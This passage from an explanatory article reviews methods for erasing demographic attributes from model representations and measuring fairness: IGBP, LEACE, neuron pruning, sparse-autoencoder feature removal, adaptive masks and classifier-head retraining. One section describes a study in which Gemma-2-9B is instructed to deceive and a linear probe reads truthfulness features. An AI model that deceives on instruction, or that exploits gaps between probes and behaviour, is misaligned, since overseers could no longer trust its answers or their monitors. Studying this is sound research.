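If a classifier recognises 90% of female nurses and 75% of male nurses, the gap for nurses is 15 points. If the gap for surgeons is −5 points, the overall gap for the two professions is √((15² + 5²)/2), or about 11 points. Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out.

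Iskander and colleagues measured this gap before and after applying IGBP, their nonlinear eraser. In most tests they removed gender from vectors of Bias in Bios biographies, and in one they removed dialect from vectors of tweets labelled for sentiment. The attacker is a neural network, and all figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Vectors | Attacker, before | Attacker, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
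|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, biographies | 99.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 | 9.9 |
| BERT fine-tuned, biographies | 98.5 | 65.5 | 13.5 | 9.6 |
| RoBERTa, biographies | 97.3 | 65.7 | 19.3 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa fine-tuned, biographies | 99.0 | 65.7 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepMoji, tweets | 75.7 | 56.5 | 30.2 | 9.2 |

On the fine-tuned BERT vectors, IGBP removed about three quarters of the attacker's advantage over always guessing "male", but the gap shrank by only slightly more than a quarter. On the tweets, the gap shrank by more than two thirds. A fall in leakage therefore doesn't reliably predict how much fairer the decisions will become.

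On RoBERTa's vectors without fine-tuning, the linear eraser R-LACE left the attacker's accuracy at 90.9% but lowered the gap from 19.3 to 11.8 points, about three quarters of the improvement that IGBP achieved. The gap may have shrunk because the profession classifier relied mainly on the linear part of the gender signal, which R-LACE had removed, while the attacker could still use the rest.

As Iskander and colleagues added rounds of IGBP, the gap fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, while task accuracy kept declining slowly. Using larger networks inside IGBP reduced the gap only slightly further.

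Part of the problem is that hiding gender and equalising true positive rates are different goals. In the earlier population, 80% of women and 30% of men work in health care. Suppose a classifier's decisions are independent of gender, so that it labels 55% of each group as health care workers. It can correctly label at most 55 of every 80 women who work in health care, or 69%, but it can correctly label all of the men who do. If it is as accurate as possible, its true positive rates will differ by 31 points because its decisions are independent of gender. Iskander and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed to satisfy any particular measure of fairness.

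### How decisions can reveal what the vectors hide

Even when no linear classifier can predict gender from a treated vector, a linear classifier trained on such vectors for another task can sometimes reveal it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that this can happen when the task has more than two classes but not, under certain conditions, when it has two. "Log-linear" models are logistic regression and its extension to several classes, the softmax classifier.

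The two-class case has a short proof. Suppose that women and men are equally common, and that no linear classifier predicts gender from the treated vectors with accuracy above ½ + ε. Someone then trains a linear classifier to decide whom to invite, and it invites a share a of women and a share b of men. Those invitations also serve as guesses about gender, if we guess "woman" for everyone invited and "man" for everyone else. The guesses are right with probability

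½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + (a − b)/2

This rule is a linear classifier for gender, so its accuracy can't exceed ½ + ε, and a − b can't exceed 2ε. Swapping the guesses gives the same limit for b − a. If no linear classifier predicts gender correctly more than 52% of the time, the invitation rates can differ by at most four percentage points. Ravfogel and colleagues state the limit as 4ε because they add the differences for both possible decisions.

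The limit depends on accuracy, but erasers such as LEACE offer a guarantee only for convex losses. In the example with different spreads, the one-sided threshold identified the group with 62% accuracy, so ε was 0.12. The invitation rates of 30% and 6% differ by 24 points, the maximum the formula allows.

The argument does not hold for more than two classes. Suppose the treated vectors form four equally common clusters, with women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and men at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess at gender. A four-class softmax classifier computes four weighted sums and picks the class with the largest. If its weights are (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), it assigns each cluster to its own class, so classes 1 and 3 contain only women and classes 2 and 4 contain only men. The predicted class therefore reveals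 gender, even though a linear probe cannot recover it from the four sums, because picking the largest sum is a nonlinear step.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on BERT vectors of biographies after applying R-LACE. For 15 pairs of professions, the predictions of two-class classifiers trained to predict profession revealed little about gender. They then trained multiclass classifiers to produce labels that reveal gender, and with four to eight classes the labels did so almost perfectly. This proves that such classifiers exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one. A language model's last step is also a softmax classifier, with a class for every token in its vocabulary, so applying a linear eraser just before that step does not guarantee that the model's words won't reveal the attribute.

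### An audit of chest X-rays

In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (November 2026), Askari and Golnari measured fairness and privacy on the same medical models. They computed vectors for the chest X-rays of 15,000 patients in the CheXpert collection, using the image models BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They then used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together and trained small neural networks to diagnose 14 conditions from the vectors.

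The fairness measure is *underdiagnosis*, the share of images showing disease that a classifier labels "No Finding". The table gives the difference in underdiagnosis, in percentage points, between each of the two younger age groups and patients aged 60 to 80, and between Black and White patients.

| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
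| Under 40 | 16.7 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 | 4.4 | 10.6 | 9.6 |

The underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 fell by two thirds with BiomedCLIP but by only a quarter with RAD-DINO. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 and over went from being slightly less likely to be underdiagnosed than the comparison group to slightly more likely (from −2.7 to +3.5 points). The racial gap hardly changed with RAD-DINO, and the estimate for BiomedCLIP is too uncertain to rule out no difference. The diagnostic AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

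These results come from three repetitions with different random splits of the patients, and Askari and Golnari call their confidence intervals crude. They also fitted LEACE on all patients, including those in the test set, because they wanted to learn what erasure does, not build a usable system. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that doctors would miss less disease in young patients, because the gap would also shrink if they missed more in the comparison group.

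Askari and Golnari use "privacy" to mean protection against *membership inference*, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a patient's record was in a classifier's training data. To measure the risk, they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each record's scores from classifiers trained with it and classifiers trained without it. Erasure barely changed this risk. For neural networks, the attacker's AUROC went from 0.698 to 0.700 with BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 with RAD-DINO.

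Simpler training helped far more. With RAD-DINO, replacing the neural network with a linear classifier lowered the attacker's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.694 without worsening diagnosis. Stopping the network's training after five passes through the data instead of 30 had nearly the same effect. Patients whose sex, race or age was easiest to read were not more exposed. In all 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the association was too small to matter by a threshold the study had set.

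After LEACE, a nonlinear neural network still predicted patients' sex from the RAD-DINO vectors almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.994 compared with 0.998. Its AUROC for age fell more, from 0.853 to 0.692. The hospital would have gained somewhat fairer diagnoses for some age groups, but erasure would have barely hidden patients' sex and would not have hidden whether their data was used in training.

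### Switching off neurons in a language model

Researchers often intervene inside a language model and look at what it writes, because the model doesn't make one decision from one vector. The simplest intervention is to zero neurons. In a feed-forward layer, each neuron computes a number for each token. The layer multiplies each neuron's fixed vector by its number and adds up the results. Zeroing a neuron removes its term from the sum. The trainable gates described earlier do much the same, but here researchers use a score to choose the neurons and don't train anything.

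Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, published in July, chose neurons with pairs of prompts that differ in one word. One pair begins "The [Christian/Muslim] was applying for the job." For each neuron i, they averaged its activation a over the tokens of each prompt and computed

score(i) = average over pairs of | aᵢ(prompt 1) − aᵢ(prompt 2) |

They then zeroed between one and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons and tested the models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups. Some questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that one can't tell, while others contain enough information to answer. For both kinds, a positive bias score means the model leans towards stereotypes, and a negative score means it leans against them. The table gives the scores on the questions about religion, in percent.

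| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous | Unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33 | 3.74 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67 | 6.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00 | 3.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50 | −1.67 |

Zeroing more neurons did not steadily reduce bias. In the smaller model, zeroing five neurons lowered one bias score and raised the other, while zeroing 40 raised both. In the larger model, zeroing 20 nearly eliminated the bias on ambiguous questions and reversed it on the other questions.

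The results are so erratic because the formula takes an absolute value. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly to the change of word, whichever direction it pushes the answer. Suppose one neuron raises the model's preference for the stereotyped answer by 3 points and another lowers it by 2, for a net bias of 1. Both neurons score highly. Zeroing only the first changes the bias to −2, and zeroing only the second changes it to 3.

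Generated text was just as unpredictable. Martra and colleagues zeroed five neurons chosen for their association with race in the smaller Llama model. In a story about a police officer approaching a Black man at night, the officer's threat to shoot became a demand to search him. In a story about a Latino family moving house, the same change introduced neighbours who hated the family. Martra and colleagues picked these examples to show the range of outcomes, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

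The interventions did little other damage. In the smaller model, scores on five tests of general ability averaged 99.5% of their original level, which is unsurprising because at most 40 of 131,072 neurons were zeroed. But Martra and colleagues did not zero the same number of random neurons for comparison, so some of the smaller changes in the bias scores may be noise. They propose a signed score based on prompts whose biased version is known in advance. That would be an improvement, though a neuron's effect on the answer also depends on how the rest of the model uses its output.

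### Subtracting sparse features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so zeroing it can remove more than intended. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It is a small network, trained on a model's internal vectors, that rewrites each vector h as a combination of many learned directions:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is called a feature, and fᵢ is how active the feature is on this input. An autoencoder may have 16,384 features, nearly all of them inactive at any given moment. To remove a set S of features, researchers subtract their contributions and let the model continue from the result:

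h̃ = h − Σ fᵢ dᵢ, summed over the features in S

This method masks features rather than the vector's own entries. Unlike a projection, it removes only as much of a direction as the masked feature contributes on a given input.

Someone still has to choose the features. In December 2025, Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, compared two ways of doing so in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. *Correlation* selects features whose activity goes along with a demographic label, so it looks for what is decodable. *Attribution* selects features that affect the answer, so it looks for what the model uses. The effect of a feature is

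log p(answer | feature as it is) − log p(answer | feature set to 0)

which Shan and Mueller approximated with gradients to avoid testing every feature separately.

They asked the model to match names with races and genders, which it needs to do well for some legitimate purposes. They also asked it to match professions with races and genders, which invites stereotypes. They measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's labels for professions and an even split. A model that labelled professions at random would appear unbiased, so the name test is needed to check that the model can still recognise groups.

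Attribution worked better for race and gender. Removing the features that affected race labels for names reduced racial bias by 34.2% and accuracy at matching names with races by 2.1%. Doing the same for gender reduced bias by 6.1% and slightly improved recognition. When Shan and Mueller instead chose features by their correlation with race in the profession task, accuracy on names fell by 14.5% and bias hardly changed.

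For education, the ranking reversed. The model had to match professions with the degrees they require, and its answers were compared with US employment statistics. Removing attribution features increased the bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's" for almost every profession. Removing correlated features reduced it by about 31%. So removing features can make the answers worse, even when they were chosen for their effect on the answer, if they carried knowledge of the individual case.

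Combining the two methods was no safer, since removing the features that both had selected could raise racial bias by more than 95%. Averages also hid opposite effects across occupations. Removing the attribution features for race made labels more even for engineers and sheriffs but less even for janitors and carpenters.

Shan and Mueller warn that heavy removal could erase abilities that people need, such as recognising minority names in translation or search. They tested one family of models on a narrow set of tasks, so their percentages may not apply to other models or tasks. Their results do suggest that a model's stereotypes about race and gender are at least partly separable from its ability to recognise groups, which is necessary for reducing bias without erasing the attribute.

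### Features that a probe reads and features that drive the answer

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, September 2026) tested how much the features a probe uses overlap with those that control a model's behaviour. The probed attribute was whether a statement is true, not a demographic trait. A linear probe read this attribute from inside Gemma-2-9B while the model, instructed to deceive, answered "True" or "False". The short answers made it easy to see when an intervention changed the model's behaviour.

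Two rankings of the autoencoder's features shared only 12 of their top 100. The first used |w · dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature's direction dᵢ lines up with the probe's weights w. The second used gradients to measure how sensitive the model's preference between "True" and "False" was to each feature.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed and the change in the probe's reading as a percentage of its original size.

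| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Highest by alignment with the probe | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Highest by gradient | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6 | 39.9 |

Intervening on the features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading three times as far as intervening on the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. An auditor who judged erasure by the probe would therefore have preferred the intervention that had less effect on the model's answers.

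Projecting out the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model did use that direction. The alignment ranking failed because it does not account for whether a feature is ever active. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a mask that accounted for both alignment and activity, 16 features had nearly the same effect as removing the whole direction.

The contrast was also weaker on new statements. When features were ranked on half of the statements and tested on the other half, removing shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that ranked highly only for the probe. The changes did not make the answers more honest. In one test, 86 of 90 changes were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

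### Masks that change during a conversation

The interventions described so far remove the same neurons or features from every input. But a neuron that contributes to a stereotype in one conversation may supply a relevant fact in another. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem therefore adjust the mask at each turn of a dialogue, without changing the model's weights, in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025). A second language model rates how biased the conversation has become, gradients identify the neurons responsible, and another test estimates how far biased ideas persist from earlier turns. The method then multiplies those neurons' activations by a gate value between 0 and 1.

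Their formula for the gate at turn t is

g = σ(αS + βC)

where S is the bias rating, C is the persistence score, and α and β are set to 1 and 0.8. As printed, this does the opposite of what they describe. If both scores are 0, the gate is 0.5 and halves the neurons' activity. If both are 1, the gate is 0.86 and nearly leaves them alone. The working system presumably reverses the sign or subtracts the result from 1.

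On BBQ, the adaptive mask lowered Mistral-7B's bias score for religion from 53.1% to 21.2%, while permanently removing neurons lowered it to 32.7%. Other methods reached lower scores than the mask for gender and race. For gender, permanent removal reached 21.5% and the mask 26.4%. For race, adding a fixed steering vector to the activations reached 19.8% and the mask 28.7%.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the main source of both the ratings that control the mask and the scores that evaluate it. This may favour the method, just as testing an eraser with the classifier it was trained against favours the eraser. Nadeem and colleagues had people check a fifth of the samples, and agreement was substantial. Even if the gains are real, an adaptive mask does not protect privacy, because the model keeps the attribute and can use it whenever the gate opens.

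### Removing the trait or correcting the decision

The argument for removal is strongest when nobody knows how the vectors will be used. A hospital can check that its own diagnostic classifier treats patients fairly, but if it shares the vectors, a recipient can train a new classifier on them to predict race or to make a decision the hospital never considered. Correcting the hospital's classifier wouldn't prevent this, but thorough removal would. However, a determined recipient could easily recover sex from the chest X-ray vectors even after LEACE was used to erase it.

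An organisation that controls a model's decisions can directly change how the model makes them. *Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) argues that removing everything sensitive from an encoder is hard, discards useful information and requires many labels. Its method leaves the encoder unchanged and retrains only the *classification head*, the last layers, which turn a vector into a decision.

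The method takes two people with the same task label but different values of the sensitive attribute, and trains the head on the average of their vectors. Suppose a vector consists of a skill score and a gender coordinate. A woman at (1, 1) and a man at (1, −1) average to (1, 0). The average keeps the skill score, but the gender coordinate is always zero, so using it doesn't help the head during training. Averaging alone would not force the head to ignore gender, because a zero input gives no signal to change the weight on that coordinate. The loss therefore has a second term, which penalises the head if its answer changes as the input moves from the average towards one of the two people, for example to (1, 0.5).

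When labels for the attribute are missing, Du and colleagues train another model to exaggerate the bias and use its confidence to guess each person's group. They report that the method reduces discrimination on several data sets with little loss of accuracy. The guesses depend on the assumption that the biased model is more confident about the favoured outcome for the favoured group.

Correcting a model's decisions lets an organisation measure what it wants to improve, such as a gap in true positive rates or in underdiagnosis. It also keeps the attribute available where it is relevant, for example when sex affects a diagnosis. But each new task needs its own correction, and the attribute can be recovered from the vectors as easily as before. Du and colleagues found that retraining the head can further improve models whose encoders have already been treated, so an organisation can combine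 the two approaches.
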